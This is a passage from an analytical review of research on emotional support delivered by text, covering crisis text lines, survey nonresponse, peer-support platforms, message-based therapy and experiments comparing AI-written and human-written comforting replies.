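A chatbot has no heartbeat or brain activity to record, so a conversation with one can't involve biobehavioral synchrony or co-regulation in the strict sense. The user's heart might speed up and slow down in response to the chatbot's messages, as it might during a film. If Feldman's theory is right, a child who talked mostly to software could miss experiences that help children learn to regulate themselves. That would be a serious loss, but it would develop over years and wouldn't show whether one conversation can calm an adult who can already read, reason and remember being loved.

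None of these recordings shows that support works because of coupling. Some benefits seem to occur without it, since partners' prewritten texts improved students' moods before exams with no live exchange.

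## Evaluations of crisis text and chat services

In most of the experiments on text, the supporter was a friend, partner or parent. On a crisis text line, someone in serious distress writes to a stranger, so a history of touch with the person replying can't explain any relief. US services have held millions of these conversations, and many users have reported how they felt afterward. But very few evaluations had a comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the relief the conversations caused.

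### From first message to safety plan

Crisis Text Line, the largest provider of crisis counseling by text in the United States, relies on volunteers. *Crisis text-line interventions* (Gould, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the volunteers get 30 hours of online training in building rapport, assessing risk and planning next steps. Paid mental health professionals monitor their conversations.

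When someone texts in, a counselor tries to build rapport and find out what is wrong, then helps the texter set a goal and work out what to do next. Counselors also rate suicide risk on a four-step ladder: thoughts of suicide, a plan, access to the means, and an intention to act within 24 hours. Each step includes the ones below it.

Many conversations end with a safety plan. For someone awake at two in the morning and afraid of being fired, the plan might name a friend to text, something to do until daylight, and what to do if the fear becomes unbearable. Counselors can also involve emergency services, but fewer than 1% of Crisis Text Line's conversations lead to an ambulance or police response, according to *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (LaForge, Teo and colleagues, 2026).

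Some people who contact a crisis text service leave before they reach a counselor. *Evaluation of Outcomes for Help Seekers Accessing a Pilot SMS-Based Crisis Intervention*, a study of Lifeline Australia's text service, counted 7,315 contacts during opening hours. Only 5,266 reached the queue for a counselor, and the service answered nearly all of those. Surveys given at the end of a conversation miss everyone who dropped out earlier.

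### What users reported

Gould and colleagues analyzed Crisis Text Line's surveys from October 2017 to October 2018. The service invited texters to answer a few questions after each conversation, unless it had sent emergency services. The researchers excluded conversations of fewer than 10 messages. Of the 380,850 remaining texters, 85,877 (22.5%) answered at least the first question, which asked whether the conversation had been helpful.

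Gould had led a similar evaluation, published in 2021, of the chat service run by the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, now called the 988 Lifeline. It used 39,911 pre-chat surveys, 13,130 of which the researchers could link to a post-chat survey.

| | Crisis Text Line | Lifeline chat |
|---|---|---|
| Users who were suicidal | 23% | Almost 84% |
| Found the conversation helpful | 86.5% | 66.8% |
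| More hopeful | 37.8% | 31.5% |
| Less overwhelmed | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Less depressed | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Less suicidal (suicidal users only) | 46.1% | 45% |

Lifeline's users were much more likely than Crisis Text Line's to be suicidal, which may partly explain why fewer of them found the conversation helpful. The abstract of the Crisis Text Line paper obscures this difference by reporting that nearly 90% of suicidal texters found the conversation helpful, when that figure covers all texters, most of whom weren't suicidal.

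On both services, far more people called the conversation helpful than reported any particular improvement in how they felt. Part of the gap on Crisis Text Line arises because nearly a quarter of respondents skipped the questions about feelings, but Gould and colleagues still counted them when calculating percentages. Among suicidal texters who did answer, about 60% felt less suicidal, 33% felt the same and 7% felt more suicidal. Even among those who answered, only 36% of texters felt less depressed. As in the experiments with friends' and partners' texts, people could value support without feeling much better.

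The strongest predictor of how texters rated the conversation was whether they thought the counselor cared. Among those who strongly agreed that the counselor was genuinely concerned about them, 98% found the conversation helpful, compared with 15% of those who strongly disagreed. Feeling cared for may well help people, but people who feel better for any reason may also judge the counselor more kindly. A survey that asks both questions at the end can't separate these explanations.

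Crisis Text Line seemed to do less for people who used it often. Among suicidal texters with more than 10 conversations in the year, 10.3% felt more suicidal at the end of the conversation they rated, compared with 3.9% of those who had only one. People with severe and lasting problems have more reason to keep coming back, so this difference doesn't mean that texting made them worse.

### The people who did not answer

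The missing surveys create much more uncertainty than the large samples suggest. If *r* is the share of users who reply, *h* is the share of repliers who were helped, and *m* is the unknown share of non-repliers who were helped, then

true share helped = *r* × *h* + (1 − *r*) × *m*.

About a third of the people who used Lifeline's chat service replied, and about two-thirds of those were helped, so respondents who were helped make up about 22% of all users (1/3 × 2/3). The total share helped also depends on how many of the people who didn't reply were helped, which is unknown.

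| Non-repliers who were helped | True share helped |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Half as many as among repliers | 44% |
| As many as among repliers | 67% |
| All | 89% |

Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey answers alone can't rule them out. With 13,130 respondents, the usual margin of error is less than one percentage point, but it accounts only for random sampling error. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow the range from 22% to 89%. For Crisis Text Line, where a smaller share of people replied, the range is about 19% to 97%.

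The calculation for Lifeline also counts everyone who filled in the first survey as having chatted. If some of them left before a counselor was free, the response rate among people who chatted was higher and the range is narrower.

Researchers can try to correct for missing answers by giving more weight to respondents who resemble the people who didn't respond. Gould and colleagues tried this with 237 variables, including the time of day, the number of messages and the words people used. The weighting hardly changed the makeup of the sample, which is mildly reassuring. However, it can't correct for differences the researchers didn't measure, which may include whether someone ended the conversation in disgust or because they were ready to sleep.

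Counselors' own reports cover more conversations than user surveys, but counselors are often unsure how the user feels. In *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, 82.6% of 259 suicidal users who answered a survey said they felt better, calmer or more relaxed, while counselors thought the user felt better after only 56% of 4,573 interventions. Counselors answered "not sure" for another 34% of the interventions, and about 85% of their definite answers were positive. The gap may therefore be due more to the difficulty of judging someone's feelings through text than to satisfied users being more likely to answer the survey.

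### What before-and-after change cannot show

Even if everyone replied, an improvement during a conversation wouldn't show that the conversation caused it. People may write when they feel worst and then recover anyway, as with the tweets that named a bad feeling. Suppose someone writes when their distress is 9 out of 10, and it would have fallen to 6 within an hour without the conversation. If it is 5 an hour later, when the conversation ends, only 1 point of the 4-point drop is due to the conversation. A before-and-after comparison can also understate the benefit. If the person's distress would have risen to 10, a conversation that kept it at 9 helped, even though the score didn't change.

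No responsible service would randomly assign suicidal people to get no reply for the sake of an experiment. Such a trial would also be hard to run, because someone in crisis is in a poor state to consider a consent form, and researchers can't easily follow up with people who haven't given their names. Suicide is rare enough, even among people who contact crisis lines, that a trial would need an enormous number of participants to detect an effect on deaths.

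The research is weak. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies published up to May 2018 and rated 80% of them at high risk of bias. Many left out the callers in greatest danger. Only three measured the effects of chat, and none measured the effects of texting.

Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, reviewed more studies, nine of phone support for suicidal adults and seven of text-based support. Distress fell consistently in studies of counselors, whether by phone or text. Spahn and colleagues call this evidence "robust", which seems too generous because they didn't formally assess the studies' quality. If most of the studies lack a comparison group that got no help, even a consistent drop in distress could reflect natural recovery rather than an effect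 of the services.

Researchers can avoid withholding help by varying the kind of help people get. In the best experiment that Hoffberg and colleagues found, a network of US phone lines trained its centers' counselors in suicide intervention at different times, in random order. Observers who didn't know the callers listened to 1,507 calls. The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end were 1.74 times as high with a trained counselor. Natural recovery can't explain a difference between two groups of callers, so what counselors said, or how they said it, must have mattered.

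No result for text is equally good. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* describes a nonrandomized Dutch trial of training counselors in motivational interviewing, a method of drawing out people's own reasons to change. Users improved about equally whether or not their counselor used the method. But the counselors hadn't fully mastered it. Only 48% of users' relevant statements favored change, well below the 78% that would indicate skilled use, so the result doesn't show that the content of a chat is unimportant. The trial also couldn't show whether either kind of chat was better than no chat.

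### Text against phone and in-person help

Comparing text with phone support is ethically easier than comparing text with no support, since everyone gets help. *A Comparative Study of the Effectiveness of Text-Based Crisis Intervention* (Alimohammadi, Roshanpajouh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of distress, with 700 texters and 737 callers in Iran. Distress fell significantly in both groups, more so among texters before the researchers controlled for initial distress.

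If texters start at a distress level of 8 out of 10 and callers at 6, and both groups end at 4, texters improve twice as much even though both groups end up equally distressed. People who start with higher distress have more room to improve, and they are also more likely to have made contact at an unusually bad moment.

The researchers did not randomly assign people to text or phone. The Iranian Registry of Clinical Trials' *Designing and Evaluating the Effectiveness of Online Text-based Intervention Model* (2022) describes the text study as a single-group study that planned to recruit from September 2022 to May 2023. The number of callers, 737, is the same as in an evaluation of an Iranian psychiatric hospital's hotline that finished collecting data in June 2022. If these are the same callers, the text and phone groups also sought help at different times and from different services. The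 text study also planned to exclude conversations that ended early, which would remove many of the people for whom texting wasn't working.

*Contact resolution among Veterans Crisis Line phone and text contacts* (Li, Legler and colleagues, 2024) is a more careful attempt to compare similar people. It uses records from 2016 to 2021, weighted so that texters and callers had similar backgrounds, health, levels of risk and reasons for seeking help. After weighting, the channels differed only slightly in how contacts ended, by about 3.4 percentage points. How a contact ended is also a poor measure of comfort, because a veteran might break off a conversation when the counselor isn't helping, when someone walks in, or when they feel calmer.

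The two channels may also differ in how much attention people get. A former worker at the Veterans Crisis Line told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that responders could be handling a second chat or text conversation at the same time. In 2025, the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the crisis line more thoroughly assess the risks to people using chat and text. If texting does worse than calling under these conditions, the cause could be a counselor's divided attention rather than the lack of a voice, just as slow typing could have affected the results of the experiment with mothers and daughters.

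Survey results for phone and text services don't show that a voice helps suicidal people more than text. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 98% of 437 suicidal callers said that the call had helped, and 88% said that it had stopped them from killing themselves. By comparison, 67% found Lifeline's chat helpful, but differences in how the surveys were done could account for much of the gap. In the phone study, counselors asked callers at the end of the call whether researchers could contact them, and 77% agreed. Interviewers then completed interviews with about 70% of the eligible people they tried to reach, on average 13 days after the call. Callers could also say that the call had helped "a little", whereas Crisis Text Line, for example, offered only yes or no.

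In a small trial reported by The Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), researchers randomly assigned 51 adolescents with recent suicidal thoughts to make a crisis plan with help by chat, make one with help in person, or work through an online safety plan on their own. The chat group was more satisfied than the in-person group and more likely to use their plan afterward. Two weeks later, nearly 40% of participants no longer reported suicidal thoughts, regardless of format.

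If the groups were equal in size, each had 17 people. With 40% free of suicidal thoughts in both the chat and in-person groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 33 percentage points in each direction, so either format could be considerably better than the other. The adolescents who worked alone did about as well, so the improvement may have had little to do with a live helper. The result on using the plan is more encouraging for text, because a plan is unlikely to help a teenager who doesn't use it. Teenagers use the plan after the conversation, so measures of calm at the end would miss this benefit.

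### Missed risks and scripted replies

A crisis counselor can comfort someone without finding out how much danger they are in. *Effects of the Canadian Suicide Prevention Service's Text Interventions on Texters' Emotions* (2025) analyzes 146 transcripts from a national textline. Nearly 79% of texters had severe suicidal thoughts on a standard questionnaire, and 27% had a specific plan. Counselors explored texters' resources and possible solutions at length but often did not complete a risk assessment. Even so, Spahn and colleagues report that 78% of texters who answered the follow-up questions said they were less upset, though few answered.

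Of the techniques the researchers examined, only praising a strength or something positive the texter had done significantly predicted a good outcome. That may be useful advice, but if they tested many techniques, one could easily reach statistical significance by chance. Counselors may also find more to praise in people who are already recovering.

LaForge and colleagues interviewed 39 people in Oregon, by voice or text, who were aged 18 to 25 and had at some time had suicidal thoughts. Of these, 26 had used a crisis text service. Many liked the privacy of texting and being able to think before replying and edit what they wrote. One had texted from an abusive home where speaking aloud might have been dangerous, so a phone call was not a better option for that person, whatever the benefits of a human voice.

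Participants' main complaint was that the replies seemed generic. One participant, Ray, asked a counselor not to suggest breathing exercises because they didn't work for him, but the counselor sent some anyway. Another compared the experience to an automated customer service chatbot. Several felt that counselors hurried them toward a list of resources when they wanted to vent or be understood. Computational studies of crisis conversations, however, have found that people are more satisfied when counselors spend less time building rapport and more time on goals and next steps. LaForge and colleagues suggest that skilled counselors build rapport quickly, while unskilled ones skip it.

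Participants called the benefits "hit or miss". Taylor did not think texting had made her much less suicidal, but it calmed her and helped clear her head. Wyn got little from the replies, yet felt steadier after recognizing that she needed help and asking for it. That benefit would come from writing rather than from the replies, but it would count as the counselor's effect in surveys taken after the conversation. LaForge and colleagues state that nobody reported feeling more distressed because of a text service, but they also quote a participant, Alex, who reported feeling "slightly worse" because of one as a teenager.

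Some participants preferred hearing a voice. Ray said it made him feel more listened to than a text did. Others expected a call to be more personal but had never used a text line.

### Chatbots and suicide risk

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people in crisis to text with either a chatbot or a human counselor. The nearest evidence comes from a 2026 review of 11 studies of chatbots and suicide. Most of these studies tested whether chatbots recognize danger and respond safely, and few measured whether chatbots comfort people.

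In the largest of these tests, McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 replies. Clinical experts had already rated how risky each question would be to answer. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions, and all three chatbots declined to answer the very high-risk ones. The chatbots did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk. ChatGPT and Claude also gave direct answers to some questions about how lethal particular methods are.

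Pichowicz and colleagues tested 29 chatbot apps with messages simulating a person whose suicidal thoughts were getting worse. None met the researchers' standard for an adequate response, though 15 met a looser one. Many did not provide contact details for emergency help, which would be among the easiest faults to fix. In another study, chatbots assessed descriptions of suicidal veterans, underrating the most urgent cases and overrating the least urgent. One of them, GPT-4o, recommended hospital for every veteran, which avoids missing an emergency but would frighten many people who needed only a conversation.

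These tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rates may not apply to current chatbots. They also didn't compare the chatbots with people answering the same messages, and human crisis workers make serious mistakes too. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study of 1,431 US phone calls from 2003 and 2004. In about half of them, the helper never asked about suicidal thoughts, and in four, the helper encouraged the caller to die. A fair test would give chatbots and trained counselors the same conversations and have clinicians judge the replies without knowing who wrote them.

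The review's few results from real users are more favorable but don't isolate the effect of talking to a chatbot. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts or continuing to have them. There was no comparison group, and the survey may have missed people who quit because the chatbot didn't help them. A pilot randomized trial in emergency departments found that patients who used Jaspr Health, a tablet program built for suicidal people, were less agitated and more satisfied than patients who got usual care. Patients used the program alongside hospital care, so the trial doesn't show what a chatbot can do for someone alone at home.

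The review concludes that deliberate clinical design, not the underlying technology, determines whether a chatbot is safe and effective. Its evidence can't support such a firm conclusion, because the specially designed programs and the general ones faced different tests. Jaspr Health had to help patients already in the care of hospital staff, while the 29 apps had to recognize an emergency on their own.

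## Peer support, everyday texting and therapy by message

People who seek comfort through written messages usually text a friend, post on a forum or write to a therapist. Most are not suicidal and never contact a crisis line. Researchers can randomly assign people to forums or therapists, which is rarely possible in a crisis. Everyday texting is harder to study because people choose whom to text and when.

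### Texting through the day

In Holtzman's laboratory experiments, support in person improved young adults' mood more than support by text. *Any Time and Place?* (Colasante, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studied support in daily life. Three times a day for two weeks, an app asked students at a Canadian university to rate, from 1 to 10, the intensity of the strongest negative emotion they had felt since the last prompt. The students used similar scales to rate how well they had managed it, how much support they had received from people who were physically with them, and how much from people who were not. The analysis covered 164 students and 6,530 prompts.

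Students managed their emotions better when they had received more support than usual of either kind. Colasante and colleagues conclude that digital support was just as effective as support in person, but this rests on comparing two products:

digital: 0.17 × 0.07 ≈ 0.012

in person: 0.11 × 0.12 ≈ 0.013

The first number in each line is how much more support students received for each extra point of intensity. The second is how much better they managed the emotion for each extra point of support. The products match partly because digital support increased more when students were very upset. Each extra point of in-person support was associated with a larger improvement than each extra point of digital support (0.12 against 0.07), but the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers did not report testing the difference. Both associations are small. Going from no support to the maximum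 was associated with managing the emotion about 0.6 points better for digital support and 1.1 points better for in-person support.

The question about digital support gave both texting and calling as examples, so the study can't separate the effects of texting from those of calling. The students also chose their channels, which could make them look equally effective even if one generally works better.

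| What went wrong | Relief from texting her sister | Relief from talking to her roommate | What the student does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarrel with the roommate | 4 | 3 | Texts |
| A failed exam | 1 | 4 | Talks |

The student gets 4 points of relief both times, so a diary study would show no difference between texting and talking. If an experimenter chose the channel for her by tossing a coin, she would get an average of 2.5 points of relief from texting and 3.5 from talking.

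Colasante and colleagues similarly suggest that digital support may have done well because it was sometimes the best or only option, for instance if the person in the room had caused the problem. Students reported about as much digital support when they had company as when they were alone, so they weren't using their phones only as a substitute for company.

The diary study therefore shows how texting works for people who choose it, while the laboratory experiments show what happens when people have no choice. Someone deciding whether to text a friend at two in the morning may care more about the diary study, but someone designing a text-only service needs to know the experimental results.

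Students who received more in-person support over the whole two weeks were better at managing their emotions than other students, but those who received more digital support were not. By contrast, Cal State Fullerton's *Supportive Texts Can Improve College Students' Mental Health* reports a survey of 3,727 students in which those who received more support by text felt less stressed and isolated. Neither comparison shows what effect texting has, because students with many friends probably get more texts, and students who are struggling may ask for more.

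### Strangers who reinterpret each other's problems

On Panoply, the forerunner of the peer support platform Koko, strangers comforted one another in writing. Morris, Schueller and Picard (2015) describe the process in *Efficacy of a Web-Based, Crowdsourced Peer-To-Peer Cognitive Reappraisal Platform for Depression*. A user wrote up to 500 characters about a stressful situation and the negative thoughts that came with it. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, screened the post for abuse and signs of self-harm.

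Other users and more paid workers then replied, after a three-to-five-minute lesson in offering empathy, spotting distorted thinking or reappraisal. The median response time was nine minutes. Users had to write a reappraisal of their own before reading other people's.

Morris and colleagues randomly assigned young adults to Panoply or to a matching website where they described the same kinds of problems but got no replies. Studies of expressive writing lack this comparison between writing about distress with replies and without them. The researchers asked everyone to use their assigned site for at least 25 minutes a week, and analyzed data from the 166 people who completed the questionnaires after three weeks.

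On a 60-point scale of depression symptoms, the average score fell from 19.4 to 15.8 with Panoply and from 18.6 to 16.3 with writing alone. After adjustment for starting scores, the difference was about 1 point and not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.5 points in Panoply's favor to 1.4 points in favor of writing alone. Panoply users reported using reappraisal more. Morris and colleagues say that Panoply users "received greater clinical benefits", but their main comparison doesn't support this.

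Panoply may have helped some people more than others. Its advantage was 5.5 points larger among the 91 participants who began with high depression scores than among the rest. Since the overall advantage was about 1 point, this implies that the less depressed participants did roughly 2 points worse with Panoply than with writing alone. People who seldom used reappraisal at the start also benefited more from Panoply, but many of them probably had high depression scores too, so this isn't independent confirmation.

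Over three weeks, Panoply users on average posted 3.3 problems and helped other people 18.3 times. Doré and colleagues (2017) analyzed the same 84 users and found that those who helped more, relative to how often they posted, had larger drops in depression and larger increases in everyday reappraisal. How often people posted their own problems predicted neither change.

Recipients rated replies with more second-person words, such as "you" and "your", as more helpful. Writing such replies predicted greater use of reappraisal later, but receiving them did not. Doré and colleagues take these words as a sign that the helper was imagining the other person's point of view.

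If helping others causes the improvement, part of Panoply's benefit came from practicing a skill, which requires neither a voice nor touch. But people who were already recovering may have had more energy to help. Helpers hadn't started out less depressed, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. The review *Understanding the benefits of extrinsic emotion regulation in depression* describes some stronger evidence from two experiments with control groups. It reports that distress and daily negative mood fell among people who helped strangers reinterpret their problems over three weeks.

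Ginosar Yaari, Boker Segal and Tamir (2026), in *Put Your Oxygen Mask on First*, found that people are less effective at making others feel better when they feel worse themselves. On a forum where everyone is upset, the people with the most to gain from helping may therefore be the least able to help. Panoply partly avoided this by paying outsiders to write some of the replies.

### Forums and moderated communities

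Online peer support usually has less structure than Panoply. *Digital peer support interventions for people with mental health conditions* (Croke, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 controlled studies with 5,825 participants. Peer support reduced depression by 0.28 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.47. It improved social functioning by 0.18 and quality of life by 0.14.

These results don't show that online peers are as good as company, because the comparison groups got their usual care, sometimes with extras such as booklets, or joined a waiting list, or got no treatment. Seven of the studies combined online support with phone calls or meetings, and about half involved professionals, so the benefits can't all be credited to peers or to text. Croke and colleagues rated 13 studies at high risk of bias, but leaving these out hardly changed the effect on depression (0.29). But participants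 nearly always knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers even in the better studies.

One large trial found no benefit, mainly because most of its participants dropped out. In *A Direct-to-Public Peer Support Program (Big White Wall) Versus Web-Based Information*, Morriss, Kaylor-Hughes and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 790 people with probable mild to moderate depression or anxiety to a moderated peer community or an ordinary health information website. Well-being did not differ between the groups after six weeks, but only 131 people answered the main questionnaire. Even if those 131 were typical of everyone who enrolled, the trial could reliably detect only a medium effect of about 0.5 or more, and the average effect on depression in Croke and colleagues' review was smaller than that. Morriss and colleagues blame the dropout on the trial being fully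 automated, which meant that nobody personally explained to participants how these unfamiliar services might help them.

Peer support may also do harm, but only five of the 29 studies in Croke and colleagues' review reported on safety. The events they recorded included suicide attempts and self-injury, but no deaths that resulted from the support. People with mental health conditions also attempt suicide without joining a forum, so these reports can't show whether peer support raised or lowered the risk.

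Morris and colleagues cite a study in which frequent participants in unstructured mental health forums became more distressed over time. Shared rumination could explain this, since a forum always has someone else ready to go over the same problem. But people may also visit more often because their condition is getting worse.

Panoply showed no sign of encouraging rumination. Scores on a questionnaire about repetitive negative thinking fell by about 4 points both with Panoply and with writing alone. Panoply's design also gave two people little opportunity to dwell on a problem together, because helpers sent short replies, many of which had to offer a different view.

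Evidence on whether professional involvement makes peer support more effective is mixed. *Effectiveness and Experiences of Online Mental Health Peer Support for Young People* reports that symptoms improved particularly when professionals took part and moderation was strict. In Croke and colleagues' review, peers working alone did at least as well as peers working with professionals (0.36 against 0.24 for depression), though the difference was not significant. However, all the evidence of benefits lasting a year or more came from programs that included professionals.

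### Therapists who write instead of speaking

In therapy by message, clients write to a trained professional without making appointments. *Message-Based vs Video-Based Psychotherapy for Depression* (Pullmann, Rouvere and colleagues, 2025) compared it with weekly video sessions of 30 to 45 minutes. Clients in the message group wrote whenever they wanted, and therapists replied between 15 minutes and 14 hours later. The researchers expected messages to work better because clients could write when they most needed help and reread the replies.

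The analysis covered 850 US adults with depression. After five weeks, clients who had improved enough stayed with their original format, and the researchers offered the others a mixture of messages and video. The first five weeks therefore give the clearest comparison of the formats. In the table, "responded" means that a client's depression score had at least halved or, if recent scores were missing, that the therapist judged the client much improved.

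| | Messages | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged by week 5 | 13.2% | 21.3% |
| Average depression score at the start (0 to 27) | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Average depression score at week 5 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Responded, among clients assessed | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| Responded, among all clients | 25% | 22% |

The difference in depression was not significant, and the published *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points in favor of messages to 0.4 points in favor of video. A large advantage for video over those five weeks is therefore unlikely. The trial had no untreated group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement either treatment caused.

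Video clients rated their relationship with their therapist somewhat higher than message clients did. Among clients who responded to treatment, the difference at week 4 was small and not significant (0.18 standard deviations). Among those who did not respond, message clients' ratings were about half a standard deviation lower than video clients'. Perhaps seeing and hearing a therapist helps clients keep trusting them when the therapy isn't working. But more people had left video therapy by then, and if they included the clients who liked their therapists least, the remaining ratings would make video look better than it was.

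Among people who had responded to therapy by message and stayed with it, 87.5% would recommend the treatment at week 12, compared with 97.2% for video.

Talkspace, which sells therapy by message, took part in the research. The researchers had predicted a different result, but the similar outcomes they found also help the case for insurance coverage. The trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts and people who said they had difficulty using messages or video, so it provides little evidence about them.

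Video therapy also differs from in-person therapy. Pullmann and colleagues cite studies that found similar outcomes for the two, but Souza, Jansen and da Silva (2026) argue in *Supporting Video-Based Psychotherapy While Asking Who Benefits and Who Remains in Treatment* that a recent comparison was too imprecise to establish equivalence. They also want researchers to report separately who starts treatment, who stops and who completes the final assessment.

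Trials have compared internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) with in-person CBT. CBT teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their behavior. In the internet version, clients work through modules on their own, and a therapist checks their progress, usually by message. An updated meta-analysis by Hedman-Lagerlöf, Carlbring and colleagues (2023) pooled 31 randomized trials covering 16 conditions. The difference between the formats was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.14.

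That is strong evidence that people can get the benefits of CBT without being in the same room as a therapist. It is weaker evidence about the effects of written comfort, because much of the treatment consists of lessons and exercises, and someone who recovers by practicing them may have received very little comfort from anyone.

The formats may also be less equal in ordinary clinics. Knapstad and Smith (2026), in *Guided internet-based treatment for anxiety and depression in Norwegian primary care*, randomly assigned 390 people to guided internet therapy or usual care, which was mostly face to face. They had planned to call internet therapy "non-inferior" only if they could rule out a disadvantage of 0.30 standard deviations. The estimated disadvantages were 0.11 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety, but the confidence intervals extended to 0.40 and 0.43, so the trial could not rule out a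 meaningful difference.

Therapists in that trial guided clients mainly by phone or video, so a lack of voice can't explain any disadvantage. They also spent about 46% less time on each client. Even so, clients' ratings of the relationship met the standard for non-inferiority.

### A bad hour and the following weeks

Therapy trials measure how people are doing over weeks. The depression questionnaire in Pullmann and colleagues' trial covers the previous two weeks, so one terrible hour may hardly affect the score. A client who messaged their therapist at two in the morning might not have received an answer until four in the afternoon, and a video client would usually have waited for the next weekly session. Neither treatment offered much comfort while a client was afraid, so their similar results can't show that text soothes people as well as a voice does.

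Relief and recovery can also occur separately. Students in Pennebaker and Beall's study felt worse just after writing about a trauma but visited the health center less often in the following months.

Colasante and colleagues came closer to measuring relief as it happened, but their prompts were at least four and a half hours apart. Many emotions would have faded in that time without any support, and students may have credited the support for the change. Panoply's replies came quickly enough to help while someone was still upset, but Morris and colleagues measured depression only at the start and after three weeks.

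A therapy trial could measure both outcomes. When clients felt distressed, researchers could randomly offer them a live text conversation or a phone call with the same therapist, and ask how they felt just before, 15 minutes in and an hour later. They could then use the usual end-of-treatment questionnaires to check whether the channel that calmed people faster also left them less depressed.

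## Short experiments on AI replies, the believed sender and bodily stress

When a chatbot gives support by text instead of a friend, peer or therapist, both the words and the recipient's belief about who wrote them usually change. Some experiments compare AI and human replies without telling participants which is which, while others give everyone AI replies but tell some participants that a human is writing. Most of these experiments last less than half an hour and rely on questionnaires, but a few have also recorded heart rate or cortisol.

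### Messages written by AI and by people

The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies with 1,233 participants. People and three chatbots (ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote comforting messages for the same everyday upsets, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. The researchers did not tell participants who had written each message. Many guessed correctly, but this did not seem to reduce the benefit.

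For anger and fear, participants found the AI messages more supportive than the human ones, and the AI messages also left them feeling more positive emotions, such as calm. For sadness, AI and human messages worked equally well.

The advantage seems to come from practical advice. Specific steps, such as a breathing technique or a way to reframe a thought, improved how people felt whether a human or an AI suggested them. This fits Shu and colleagues' finding that anxious people preferred practical suggestions while sad people preferred a new perspective. It would also explain why AI did better for fear than for sadness.

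Adding or removing a sentence that acknowledged the person's feelings made no difference. This is surprising because each extra sentence of empathy on Nozaki and Mikolajczak's forum went with a higher rating. But only 196 people took part in the test of acknowledgment, according to *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, an earlier report on four of the studies. If they formed two equal groups, the test could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, so a smaller benefit is quite possible.

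AI also did well compared with professionals. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 people rated replies to accounts of verbal harassment. They judged AI better at taking the other person's perspective than human experts (*d* = 0.53) or untrained writers (*d* = 0.62). The experts did no better at this than the untrained writers, and scored lower than them on validating emotions.

Some of this success may come from a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues identified ten tactics for expressing empathy, such as paraphrasing what someone said and validating their feelings, and found that AI models consistently combine them in a pattern that people like. A short experiment favors a formula because the reader has little time to notice it. The young people LaForge and colleagues interviewed had complained of generic replies from human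 crisis counselors, and someone who writes to a chatbot every night might come to have the same complaint.

The human writers in these comparisons were also at a disadvantage because, unlike a friend, they knew nothing about the person they were comforting. A friend of someone afraid of being fired may know that the manager schedules a talk after every presentation, which a stranger wouldn't know, however skilled they were at writing sympathetic messages.

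### The same words under two labels

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, had AI reply to people's accounts of emotional situations, then told some of these people that a human had written the reply. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people who thought the reply came from a human found it more empathic and supportive. They also reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The more participants suspected that AI had helped the supposed human, the less empathy and support they perceived.

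In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated one of the nine studies with a different AI model. Participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. On average, the 272 people in the analysis rated its empathy 9.2 out of 10 if they thought a human had written it, and 8.5, still a high score, if they thought AI had. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original study.

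In *Emotional Support through AI*, Hu (2026) found no such difference. In this experiment, 279 people vented about their problems and AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed that a human was helping. Both groups felt less stressed, less lonely and better supported afterward, by similar amounts.

The results may differ partly because relief and feeling cared for are different outcomes. Believing that a human is replying should matter most for feeling cared for, since "I'm so sorry, I can feel how much this hurts" is comforting only if the reader believes someone is sorry. But a breathing exercise should slow a person's breathing whoever suggests it. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. In Zhao's study, the label clearly affected ratings of shared feeling and care, but had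 a smaller, non-significant effect on ratings of how well the reply seemed to understand the person.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Rubin and colleagues' participants also felt better when they thought a human had replied, while Hu's participants felt about equally supported whether they believed the reply came from a human or an AI. Chance may explain some of the conflict. If Hu's groups were equal in size, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.34 standard deviations, but it would miss a true difference of 0.2 about six times in ten.

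Hu's results also don't show that the replies caused the relief, because the experiment, unlike the Panoply trial, had no group that vented without getting a reply.

### When a human listener feels like a judge

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, found that an AI label on a supportive reply can make people feel better. In their first study, 600 people imagined arriving late for work because of a traffic jam and heard a recording of their supervisor being rude about it. They then wrote about the incident to either a coworker or an AI system. Both groups heard the same recorded supportive reply, so its wording and voice could not cause a difference between them.

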